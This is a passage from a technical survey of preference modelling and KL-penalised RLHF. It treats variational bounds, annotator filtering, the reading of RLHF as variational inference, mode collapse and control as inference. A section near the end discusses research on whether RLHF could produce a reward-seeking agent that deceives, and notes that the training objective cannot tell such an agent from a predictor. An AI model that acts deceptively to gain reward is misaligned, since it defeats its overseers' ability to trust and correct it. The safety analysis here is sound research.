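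Chidambaram and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards that are linear in features of the text. If half of a population has one set of tastes and the other half has exactly the opposite, each response wins half of its comparisons whatever those tastes are. One binary choice per user therefore cannot reveal the tastes, even with an unlimited number of users. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Their method accordingly needs several choices from the same annotator, which they describe as its only requirement beyond those of ordinary reward modelling.

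Some models move z into the comparison plate. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) draws a new hidden type for every comparison and sums over the types separately each time. This suits one of the two situations the paper mentions, a single person whose priorities change with the context. The other is a population of people with different priorities. If each of them makes several choices, the model gives two accurate choices in a row a probability of 0.36 and so does not use the evidence that they come from the same person.

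### One KL term per annotator

The position of z in the plates also determines the evidence lower bound. For an annotator with m comparisons, the factor p(z) occurs once and the label factor m times, so the bound on the log-likelihood of their choices is

Σ_j E_q[log p(ℓ_j | z)] − KL(q, p(z))

with j running from 1 to m. Hoffman, Blei and colleagues (2012), in *Stochastic Variational Inference*, treat the general case, in which every observation has its own local hidden variables and all observations share some global ones. For annotators, the "observation" is a person's whole set of choices, and its local variable is z.

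Many implementations average the log-probabilities over an annotator's m comparisons instead of summing them. Dividing the bound by m gives the average log-probability minus KL/m, whereas the Variational Preference Learning objective in Kim and Kim subtracts the whole weighted KL. The weight must therefore be 1/m to match the bound, and a weight of 1 is correct only for annotators with a single comparison. Poddar and colleagues' derivation has a related mismatch, because its log-likelihood sums over z separately for each comparison while its q is based on several choices by the same annotator. The result is still a valid lower bound, but on the probability of isolated choices rather than the annotator's whole record.

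Subtracting the KL m times gives a q proportional to the prior times the m-th root of the likelihood. For an annotator who picks the accurate response ten times in a row, the exact posterior odds in favour of accuracy are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. With the KL counted ten times, the odds are 3 to 1, the same as after one choice. More data of the same kind never makes q more confident. Tuning the KL weight can correct this if all annotators make about the same number of comparisons, but no single weight is right for both an annotator with 5 comparisons and one with 500. Kim and Kim found that z often carries no information about the user. They attribute this to noisy feedback and to reward networks that can predict choices without z, but an excessive KL term also makes it more likely.

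*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses the log-likelihood of each user's whole dataset and one KL term per user, which is the correct number. The objective equals the bound when its adjustable coefficient is 1.

### A choice makes the two rewards dependent

So far the rewards have been fixed functions of the text and z. Some models treat them as random, for example to represent uncertainty about them. The rewards of two responses may then be independent before the label is known, but both have arrows into the label, so knowing it opens the trail r → ℓ ← r′ and can make them dependent. This effect is called explaining away, because once an event is known, evidence for one cause makes another less likely.

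Suppose that r and r′ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an annotator reports the difference r − r′ with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the report is 2, the expected value of r rises from 0 to 2/3 and that of r′ falls to −2/3. If we then learn that r′ is −2, the expected value of r returns to 0, because the second response's low reward accounts for the whole reported difference.

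To calculate the posterior variances, add the information in the report to that in the prior. This gives the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix:

precision = [2, −1; −1, 2],  covariance = ⅓ [2, 1; 1, 2]

Each reward has variance 2/3, and the two have covariance 1/3. Their difference therefore has variance 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

Mean-field variational inference restricts q to distributions in which the hidden variables are independent. Blei and colleagues point out that such a q can match any single variable's distribution but cannot represent correlation. In their example, a correlated two-dimensional Gaussian, the best independent approximation has the right mean but variances that are too small. For a Gaussian posterior, each mean-field variance is one divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of the precision matrix, which here is 1/2.

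| Posterior variance | Exact | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| r′ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| r − r′ | 2/3 | 1 |
| r + r′ | 2 | 1 |

The approximation understates the variance of each reward and of their sum, but overstates the variance of the difference, which is the only quantity a Bradley–Terry model uses. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for Bayesian linear regression. When all coefficients have the same prior variance, mean-field inference never underestimates the predictive variance on average over the training inputs, even though it underestimates the variance of the individual coefficients. The paper also proves that the ratios of mean-field to exact variance average 1 over the principal axes of the posterior. In the example, they are 3/2 for the difference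 and 1/2 for the sum.

With one report, the approximation has little effect on predictions. The probability that a second report would also favour y is 85% under the exact posterior and 83% under the approximation. After ten reports on the same pair, the variance of the difference is 0.10 under the exact posterior and 0.18 under the approximation, and the approximate variance approaches twice the exact variance as reports accumulate. Odgers and colleagues construct a high-dimensional case in which mean-field inference does not reduce the predictive variance below its prior value. The error would matter most to a developer who uses uncertainty to decide which pairs to label next, because it makes pairs with many reports look more uncertain than they are.

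For a single pair, the mean-field answer is exact if the hidden variables are the sum and the difference of the rewards, because these are independent in the posterior. In larger models, it can be enough to model some of the dependent variables jointly. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (Zhong, Mukherjee and Sen, 2025) analyses a network model whose data are measurements on pairs of individuals. It shows that a fully independent approximation is suboptimal for this model and that a partly grouped one works.

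### Filtering on agreement

Developers often have several people judge the same pair and discard the pairs on which they disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which includes a benchmark for reward models, removed 15% of its samples for this reason. Agreement is a common effect of the annotators' labels, so keeping only the agreed pairs conditions on a node where arrows meet. This opens previously closed trails between the annotators' labels and between their tastes.

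Suppose that all annotators share one reward function, follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge each pair independently. If one annotator prefers y with probability p = σ(Δ), two annotators both choose y with probability p² and both choose y′ with probability (1 − p)². Among the pairs that survive the filter, y therefore wins with probability

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = σ(2Δ)

If the data include only pairs on which two annotators agreed, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit will learn reward differences twice their true size. A response that people prefer 73% of the time appears to win 88% of the time. More generally, requiring k annotators to agree multiplies the differences by k. The ranking of the responses does not change, but in training with a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β, so the policy will move further from the reference policy than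 the developer intended. Comparing the model's predictions with fresh, unfiltered choices reveals the error. The developer can correct it by using σ(2Δ) in the loss, where Δ is the reward difference, or by keeping the disputed pairs.

If annotators have different tastes, the filter also changes the mix of comparisons in the data. Suppose half of them prefer longer responses with probability 0.9 and the other half prefer shorter ones with the same probability, while everyone chooses the more accurate response with probability 0.9. Two random annotators agree on 82% of the pairs that differ in accuracy but on only 50% of those that differ in length, so the filter removes length pairs at a much higher rate. Two annotators who agree on a length pair have the same taste with probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 for two random annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024)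 found that most disagreements in human-labelled preference data came from causes such as underspecified tasks and response style, so this kind of selection is likely in practice.

Filtering annotators by their answers can have a similar effect. In an experiment on image generation, *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) excluded annotators whose stated probabilities that X beats Y and that Y beats X added up to more than 1.1. The remaining 29 of 60 people were more certain of their preferences, so the measured differences grew. The paper treats the larger differences as a benefit, and the excluded answers were inconsistent, but the result describes only the preferences of those 29 people.

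*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) changes labels instead of discarding pairs. It keeps a label if two reward models both rank the pair the same way, and flips it otherwise. In a check, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, so the flips mostly corrected mistakes. However, the labels now depend on the two reward models as well as the annotators. A Bradley–Terry fit to such labels can learn which response is better, but its reward differences no longer measure how often people would prefer one response to the other.

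### Checking a published objective

These results suggest a procedure for checking whether a published loss matches the model it is supposed to come from:

1. List every quantity in the model, mark the known ones, and draw the arrows and plates from the paper's description.
2. Write down the product of factors and compare it with the loss. Any factor that is missing from the loss must be a constant.
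3. Count the KL terms. There should be one per copy of each hidden variable, after allowing for any averaging.
4. Find the hidden variables that share a known effect, and check whether q uses that effect and allows the variables to depend on each other.
5. Look for any filtering that used the labels, and add it to the graph as a known node.

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Variational Reward Modeling, in which the prompt determines hidden weights on objectives such as safety and helpfulness, and the prompt and response together determine hidden features such as coherence. The reward depends on the weights and features. The objective is the expected log-probability of the recorded choice, minus one KL term for the weights and one for each response's features. This number of KL terms is correct if every prompt and response appears in only one comparison.

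The arrows are a bigger problem, because the KL terms compare q with fixed priors that do not depend on the text. In the model that the objective bounds, the text therefore has no influence on the choice. The two responses' features have the same prior, so the responses are interchangeable and the recorded winner wins with probability exactly 1/2. The bound therefore cannot exceed log ½ = −0.693 per comparison. A reward function that gives every response the same score reaches this maximum if q equals the priors. Any other reward function stays below it, because q treats the two responses' features as independent although the choice makes them dependent.

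Liu and colleagues report that VRM outperforms existing reward models, so training must either stop well before this optimum or give the KL terms less weight than the published formula does. Priors that depend on the prompt and response would restore the missing arrows.

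## Turning a reward into a target distribution

A reward model scores individual responses, while a policy is a probability distribution over all of them. The standard pipeline's penalised objective links the two because, for each prompt, exactly one distribution maximises it, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

### From penalised reward to a distance

Fix a prompt x and write the objective as J(π):

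J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Writing out the KL divergence and moving β outside the average gives

J(π) = β E_π[r(x, y)/β + log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

= β E_π[log(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) − log π(y | x)]

The product π_ref exp(r/β) is never negative, but it does not add to one over the responses. Its sum is the normalising constant

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing the product by Z(x) gives the target distribution π*. The product therefore equals Z(x) π*(y | x), and substituting this into the last line gives

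J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

Z(x) is the same for every policy, so maximising J means minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*. The maximum is β log Z(x), and only π* reaches it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the equivalence also holds within any restricted set of policies. This matters because a network may be unable to represent π* exactly. Fan instead derives π* with a Lagrange multiplier and lists the conditions: β is positive, rewards have an upper limit, and the policy gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

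Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, poor, fair and good, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.739. These sum to Z = 2.154, so the target probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.5, they are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. In the table, we check the identity for three policies at β = 1, where log Z = 0.77.

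| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | J | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Target | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Always the good response | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.07 |

In every row, J and the KL from the target add up to 0.77. The policy that always gives the good response earns the most reward, but it has a lower J than the untrained reference policy.

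### Variational inference and the Gibbs variational principle

Dividing J by β gives E_π[r/β] − KL(π, π_ref). This is the evidence lower bound with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. By the identity, π* is the posterior and log Z is the log-evidence, so KL-penalised reinforcement learning is variational inference.

Because KL divergence is never negative, the identity also expresses log Z as the solution of a maximisation problem:

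log Z(x) = max over π of { E_π[r(x, y)/β] − KL(π, π_ref) }

This is the Gibbs variational principle. Graphical-model theory usually states it with a single score for each outcome, here s(y) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β:

log Z(x) = max over π of { E_π[s(y)] + H(π) }

where H is the entropy. Log Z and negative entropy are convex duals, meaning that a maximisation of this kind recovers either one from the other. The theory adds that the derivative of log Z with respect to s(y) is π*(y | x), so the derivative with respect to 1/β is the target's average reward. In the example, log Z rises from 0.77 to 2.11 as 1/β goes from 1 to 2. The slope of 1.35 lies between the average rewards of the two targets, 1.06 and 1.59.

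The principle is useful because computing Z exactly would require summing over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ responses of 200 tokens. Estimating J takes only samples from the policy, their rewards, and their probabilities under the policy and the reference. In many graphical models the entropy is as hard to compute as Z, but a language model's entropy can be estimated from samples because the exact probability of each one is available.

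*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states. It describes the equivalence as mathematically the same as the basic proof behind variational inference, and as already known from control as inference, which treats decision-making as inference in a graphical model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley's contribution was an argument about how to think about fine-tuning.

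### The argument for the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues first consider training without a penalty, where maximising average reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, because always giving the top response is optimal even if training samples every possible text equally often. A perfect reward would not prevent it either, since people can agree that one response is best without wanting a model that produces nothing else. Korbak and colleagues cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation, where only the best output might seem necessary, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output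 is often poor.

The KL penalty removes the problem. One can still describe the result as reinforcement learning with the modified reward r + β(log π_ref − log π), but this reward depends on the policy being trained, and nothing in reinforcement learning justifies choosing it. In the Bayesian description, the penalty follows from taking the reference policy as the prior.

The Bayesian description also separates modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, from inference, which means approximating it. To ban swearing, for instance, a developer could multiply π_ref by 1 for clean text and 0 for the rest, which keeps the relative probabilities of all clean texts. The developer could then approximate this target by training a policy or by sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable samples. A bad result can come from a target that misrepresents what people want or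 from a poor approximation to a good target, and the two problems need different fixes.

Finally, they argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without divergence minimisation, while divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. They call this a double dissociation. Their example of the second case is Generative Distributional Control, which minimises forward KL. Its objective is not an average reward over the policy's own samples, but its results are comparable to those of KL-penalised training. They conclude that divergence minimisation explains why the KL-penalised method works, and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

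No experiment on the KL-penalised objective can show whether it is better understood as reward maximisation or as distribution matching, because the identity makes the two descriptions the same function of the policy. The argument for distribution matching therefore depends on related methods. Generative Distributional Control is good evidence that matching a sensible target is enough. The claim that pure reward maximisation degenerates gives weaker support, because it is about the optimum, and real training may stop long before reaching it.

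### What counts as evidence

Bayes' rule updates on an observed event, but exp(r/β) is not the probability of any recorded choice. Korbak and colleagues therefore define an event to update on, using a binary "optimality" variable that is true with probability exp(r). This sets β = 1 and requires rewards of zero or less. The requirement is easy to meet, because subtracting the highest reward from all the rewards leaves π* unchanged. In the example, optimality then has probability 0.14 for the poor response, 0.37 for the fair one and 1 for the good one. If a developer sampled from the reference policy and kept each response with that probability, about 29% would be kept, and those responses would follow π*. This rule for keeping responses is stipulated rather than derived from the preference data.

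The stipulation is unnecessary when the reward is already the log-probability of a real event. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the target at β = 1 is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Comparisons suggest an event of their own: the response beats a fresh sample from the reference policy. Under Bradley–Terry, response y does so with probability

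Σ_y′ π_ref(y′ | x) σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

which is 0.39 for the poor response, 0.62 for the fair one and 0.80 for the good one. Multiplying by the reference probabilities and renormalising gives the posterior in the second row.

| Distribution | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Conditioned on one win | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
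| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

One win is weak evidence. Two samples from the same policy are equally likely to win, so the average chance of winning is 1/2, and conditioning on a win can at most double a response's probability. The target at β = 1, however, more than triples the probability of the good response. No value of β reproduces the literal posterior, because matching the odds between poor and fair would require β ≈ 2.2, and matching those between fair and good would require β ≈ 3.9.

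Soft best-of-n sampling connects the two updates. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes it, the method draws n responses from the reference model and picks one at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with reward. With two responses and a temperature of 1, the chance of picking each is its Bradley–Terry probability of beating the other, so the output follows the literal posterior exactly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the output approaches the target as n grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/n. In the example, the average reward at n = 2 is 0.69, 35% below the target's. The paper's bound limits the shortfall to 20% at n = 10 and 2.4% at n = 100.

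With more than two responses, this selection rule is the first step of the Plackett–Luce model. The target at β = 1 is therefore the posterior given that an annotator picks the response first out of an unlimited number of reference samples, a much stronger event than winning one comparison.

### The meaning of β

The same contest gives β a meaning in terms of annotators. Choices depend on r/β when the judge's noise is β times that of the people who labelled the data. Setting β = 0.5 amounts to updating on the first pick of a judge who is half as noisy. The effect on any two responses is

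π*(y | x) / π*(y′ | x) = [π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] × (odds that annotators prefer y to y′)^(1/β)

If annotators prefer y to y′ 73% of the time, the odds are about e, and setting β = 0.2 raises them to the power 1/β = 5, which multiplies the probability of y relative to y′ by e⁵ ≈ 148. The developer chooses this exponent, and the data do not determine it. The calculation also requires rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, which changes with regularisation or with filtering comparisons by annotator agreement.

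β is also an exchange rate. When a developer lowers it slightly, the target's average reward rises by about β for each unit of KL added. Dymetman shows that each target is the closest distribution to the reference among all those with the same average reward, so no policy in the example can reach a reward of 1.06 at a KL below 0.30.

Even so, Dymetman argues that the value of β has "no transparent meaning" and proposes that, when a checker marks each output valid (1) or invalid (0), developers instead specify the share of valid outputs they want and compute β from it. For a target that is 90% valid, β must be about 0.23 if the base model's outputs are 10% valid, and about 0.45 if they are 50% valid. If 90% of the outputs are already valid, β is infinite, which leaves the model unchanged. A fixed β therefore gives different target shares for base models that differ in validity. To compute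 β, developers must first estimate the base model's share of valid outputs, which they can do by checking a batch of them.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters. They also don't explain why, in experiments, average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference during training. Part of this follows from the formula for π*. If the rewards of reference samples are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the target's average reward exceeds the reference's by s²/β and its KL from the reference is s²/(2β²), so the gain in reward is s√(2KL). This relation holds across the targets for different values of β, but it doesn't explain why a policy in training at one fixed β should pass through similar distributions.

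### Whether the penalty preserves diversity

Later work largely accepts the identity but disputes the claim that the penalty protects the model's variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formally defends the penalty, concluding that the policy cannot collapse because the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. But some of those probabilities can be negligible. With β = 0.1, the target in the three-response example gives the good response a probability of 99.99% and the poor one about 1 in 80 million.

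*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that successful optimisation should produce collapse because of the form of the target distribution. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so at β = 0.001 a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000. When two responses have equal rewards, the target keeps their reference odds at every β, so a correct answer that the reference policy gives a third as often as another stays a third as probable.

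Their remedy changes the target by raising the rewards of good but rare responses until all good responses have the same target probability. For two equally good responses with reference probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, this means adding β log 3 to the reward of the rarer one. They report that language models and a model that designs molecules then produce more diverse output with no loss of quality.

These results are evidence against Korbak and colleagues' claim that the penalty maintains diversity, but the analysis behind them also separates modelling from inference, since it attributes the problem to the target distribution. The two groups disagree partly because they mean different things by diversity. For Korbak and colleagues, the prior is meant to preserve the reference policy's proportions among equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues want equal coverage of good answers, which the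 reference policy may never have had.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward term and describes the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes outcome probabilities proportional to rewards. The penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference.

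Dymetman shows how inference can add to the collapse. In a toy experiment, each sequence has three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match are valid. The policy could use only the previous token to choose the next one, so it could not represent the target. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three valid sequences, which make up only about half of the base model's valid output. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on a single sequence. Dymetman predicts qualitatively that larger models will also collapse at small β, but gives no formal guarantee.

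### Replacing the reference policy with an entropy bonus

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning drops the reference policy and rewards the policy's entropy instead. By the same derivation, its target is proportional to the exponential of the reward divided by the entropy coefficient, which amounts to a uniform prior over all texts. This prior is dangerous for language because it doesn't favor fluent text over nonsense. If we add a thousand nonsense strings to the three-response example, each with a reward of −2 and almost no probability under the reference policy, they barely affect π*, but with an entropy coefficient of 1 they receive 92% of the probability under the maximum-entropy target.

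Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared maximum-entropy and KL-penalised training on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries. At a learning rate where KL-penalised training worked well, maximum-entropy training over-optimised at all three sizes, meaning that the reward model's scores rose while quality fell. Even at learning rates ten and twenty times lower, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never outperformed its starting model with any of the six entropy coefficients tested.

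They attribute the difference to how each term responds as the policy drifts from the reference. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable. The evidence is limited to one task, one family of models and a single run per setting. They also divided the entropy term by response length, so the objective was not exactly the one with the uniform-prior target.

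The results complicate the double dissociation. Maximum-entropy training also minimises a divergence to a target, so if it fails, minimising a divergence is not sufficient and the choice of prior matters. At the lower learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved about as much with an entropy coefficient of zero, which is plain reward maximisation, so unpenalised training can be useful if the model changes slowly and training stops early.

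### Whether the trained model is a conditioned predictor

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use the identity in *Conditioning Predictive Models* to address a safety question. A pretrained language model may be a predictor of text. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it might still be a predictor, now conditioned on the text having some property, or it might have become an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deception. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is true, developers can make a model safer by choosing a safe condition. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to ensure the hypothesis is true if Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice.

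Hubinger and colleagues also discuss which condition a given reward corresponds to. In their simplest case, the reward is 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and they equate maximising it with conditioning on a cat. With a penalty, the two are equivalent only in the limit as β approaches 0. If 10% of the reference model's pictures contain cats, only 23% do under the target at β = 1. With no penalty, Dymetman's analysis shows that every distribution over cat pictures is optimal, including one that repeats a single picture. A reward for beauty is harder to interpret, because the model might condition on a beautiful world or on someone trying to please the rater. They therefore recommend using the logarithm of a person's estimated probability that the output has the desired property, or at least a reward with limits.

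They acknowledge two gaps between theory and practice. The theorem doesn't cover early stopping, a common way to limit KL, although they cite evidence that an explicit penalty gains no more true reward. Models also often show mode collapse after RLHF, which they treat as a departure from the theoretical limit and a possible sign of other departures. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis weakens that inference, because the limit itself is concentrated when β is small.

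A larger difficulty is that J depends only on the probabilities of responses to the training prompts. A predictor and a deceptive agent that gave the same response probabilities on those prompts would have the same J, even if they behaved differently on other prompts.

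## Splitting the target into token-by-token decisions

The target distribution π* assigns a probability to each complete response, but a language model generates one token at a time. Token probabilities that reproduce the target always exist, because any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. These probabilities are hard to compute because the right probability for the first token depends on the rewards of every response that begins with it.

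### Undirected graphs and whole-text rewards

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, describe the mismatch in terms of graphs. A next-token model is a directed graph with an arrow from each token to every later one. The target is an undirected graph, which has lines instead of arrows. Its factors are non-negative functions that need not be probabilities, and each covers a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write the distribution as

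p(y) = (1/Z) ∏_c ψ_c(y_c)

where c runs over the cliques and Z is the normalising constant. Reading independence is simpler than in a directed graph: two nodes are independent given a set of known nodes if every path between them goes through that set. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem connects the lines to the formula. If every outcome has positive probability, a distribution has all the independences in the graph exactly when it is a product of factors over the graph's cliques. Two tokens can therefore lack a line only if log p(y) splits into terms that never contain both.

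The target's log-probability, log π*, is log π_ref + r/β minus a constant, log Z. Suppose the reward depends on whether the last word of a poem rhymes with the first. This reward can't be written as a sum of terms that each contain only one of those words, so the graph needs an edge between them. A reward model that reads the whole text can link every pair of tokens. The graph is then a single clique, and its structure doesn't make it any easier to compute Z, which is a sum over all texts.

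Local rewards can make the sum much shorter. Suppose each reward depends on two neighbouring tokens, as a penalty for repeating a word does, and the reference policy also looks back only one token. The graph is then a chain, and for three tokens the sum rearranges to

Σ_{y₁,y₂,y₃} f(y₁, y₂) g(y₂, y₃) = Σ_{y₁,y₂} f(y₁, y₂) [Σ_{y₃} g(y₂, y₃)]

The bracket depends only on y₂, so we need to compute it only once for each value of y₂. It is called a message from y₃ to y₂, and repeating this step along the chain is called message passing, or belief propagation. For 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, while the full sum has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ terms.

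Local rewards are not enough in practice, because a modern language model conditions each token on all the previous ones and so already links them all. Writing a reward as a sum over tokens also doesn't make it local. Blondel and colleagues note that any whole-text reward can be written this way by assigning all of it to the last token, but that token's reward still depends on the whole text.

### Optimality variables and backward messages

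Control as inference applies message passing to decisions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) models a chain of states s_t and actions a_t, where each state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Levine gives each step its own optimality variable, which is true with probability exp(r(s_t, a_t)), whereas Korbak and colleagues used one variable for the whole response. This probability requires rewards to be non-positive, but Levine points out that an undirected factor exp(r) gives the same inference without that restriction.

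The optimal policy is the distribution over actions given that every optimality variable is true. To find it, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state it computes a message, the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions. With the reference policy as the prior and one reward at the end of the text, the message at a partial response s is

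m(s) = average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of s

Under the target, the total probability of all responses that begin with s is π_ref(s) m(s)/Z. Dividing this quantity for s followed by token a by the same quantity for s gives the next-token rule:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) m(s, a) / m(s)

The soft value of s is V(s) = β log m(s). It is close to the average reward of the completions when β is large and to the highest reward when β is small, which is why it is called a "soft" maximum.

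Suppose responses consist of two tokens, each *a* or *b*, and all four responses are equally likely under the reference policy. Let exp(r/β) be 4 for *aa*, 1 for *ab*, 2 for *ba* and 1 for *bb*. The message after *a* is the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5, and the message after *b* is the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5. The message at the start is the average of these, 2, so the first token should be *a* with probability 0.5 × 2.5/2 = 0.625. After *a*, the second token should be *a* with probability 0.5 × 4/2.5 = 0.8. The response *aa* then has probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches the target, where its weight is 4 out of 8.

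Using average rewards in place of the soft values would give a different first-token probability. With β = 1, the four rewards are 1.39, 0, 0.69 and 0, so the average is 0.69 after a and 0.35 after b, which gives a probability of about 0.586.

Another option is to average rewards over the trained policy's completions instead of the reference policy's. *VIMPO* (2026) uses this expected return and describes it as the standard choice in RLHF methods with a learned value function. One advantage is that it avoids estimating future KL penalties. In the example, if the policy already chooses the second token correctly, the expected rewards are 1.11 after a and 0.46 after b, and using them as values gives a first-token probability of 0.656. This is too high because the second choice adds a larger KL penalty after a (0.19) than after b (0.06). Subtracting these penalties gives the soft values, log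 2.5 ≈ 0.92 and log 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

The errors are small here, but they can reverse a preference. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy is equally likely to open with either of two sentences. After the first, 1% of its completions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. After the second, every completion earns 0.3. The target gives the first opening a probability of 92%, but a policy based on the reference completions' average rewards would give it 5%. Favouring the first opening is correct because the policy can learn to write one of the correct completions after it.

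### Whether a next-token model can look ahead

The message recursion is exact for text, but it needs a message for every partial response, and the number of partial responses grows exponentially with length. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* that the recursion is the same as belief propagation when the states form a tree. Partial responses form a tree because each has only one predecessor. Blondel and colleagues show that converting next-token scores into rewards takes time proportional to the vocabulary size times the length, while the reverse conversion takes exponential time.

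Blondel and colleagues also derive the recursion from the chain rule of probability, without starting from reinforcement learning. They use it to answer critics who consider next-token prediction inherently short-sighted. If models can represent any function, the best next-token model and the best whole-sequence model define the same distribution, so the next-token scores must already include the value of what comes later. On this view, a model's failure to plan comes from not reaching the optimum rather than from the objective.

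They support this with experiments on tiny synthetic language models, for which they could compute the normalising constant exactly. A next-token model and a whole-sequence model trained on the same data reached the same loss. They also prove that if every next-token score is within ε of its ideal value, the KL divergence from the target is at most 2Tε for responses of up to T tokens. This bound is very loose. With ε = 0.01 and T = 200, it is 4, but each token contributes at most ε²/2, so the total divergence cannot exceed 0.01.

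Small errors in the scores are therefore acceptable, but making them that small may be difficult. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a next-token network has to estimate the value of all possible continuations using only the text so far, whereas a reward model can read the finished response. The results from tiny models are not evidence that a large model can do this for long texts.

### Why exact inference takes risks

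When a model writes text without outside input, the chosen token completely determines the next state. The model samples its tokens at random, but training can change their probabilities. Other kinds of randomness, such as a user's reply, are outside the policy's control. Levine shows that exact inference treats both kinds alike. Let Q(s, a) be the soft value of taking action a in state s, and s′ the next state:

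known next state: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

random next state: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)]

The second formula is optimistic, because one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. Suppose a policy must choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 5 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, but with β = 1 its value under exact inference is log(0.9 + 0.1e⁵) ≈ 2.76, more than the sure reward. If the reference policy chooses each option half the time, exact inference raises the probability of gambling to 85%.

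The error comes from conditioning on success, which makes both good choices and good luck more probable. Given that the policy gambled and the outcome was "optimal", the probability that the gamble succeeded is 94%, although its real chance is 10%. Levine interprets this as an agent that can influence the world but is penalized for changing the world's probabilities. A real agent that acts on this assumption can do great harm, because it gives too little weight to unlikely disasters.

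The size of the error depends on β. At β = 10, the gamble's value under exact inference is 0.63, which is close to its average and below the sure reward. At β = 0.1, its value is 4.77, close to the best possible outcome. Lowering β to get more reward therefore also makes exact inference overvalue gambles more.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

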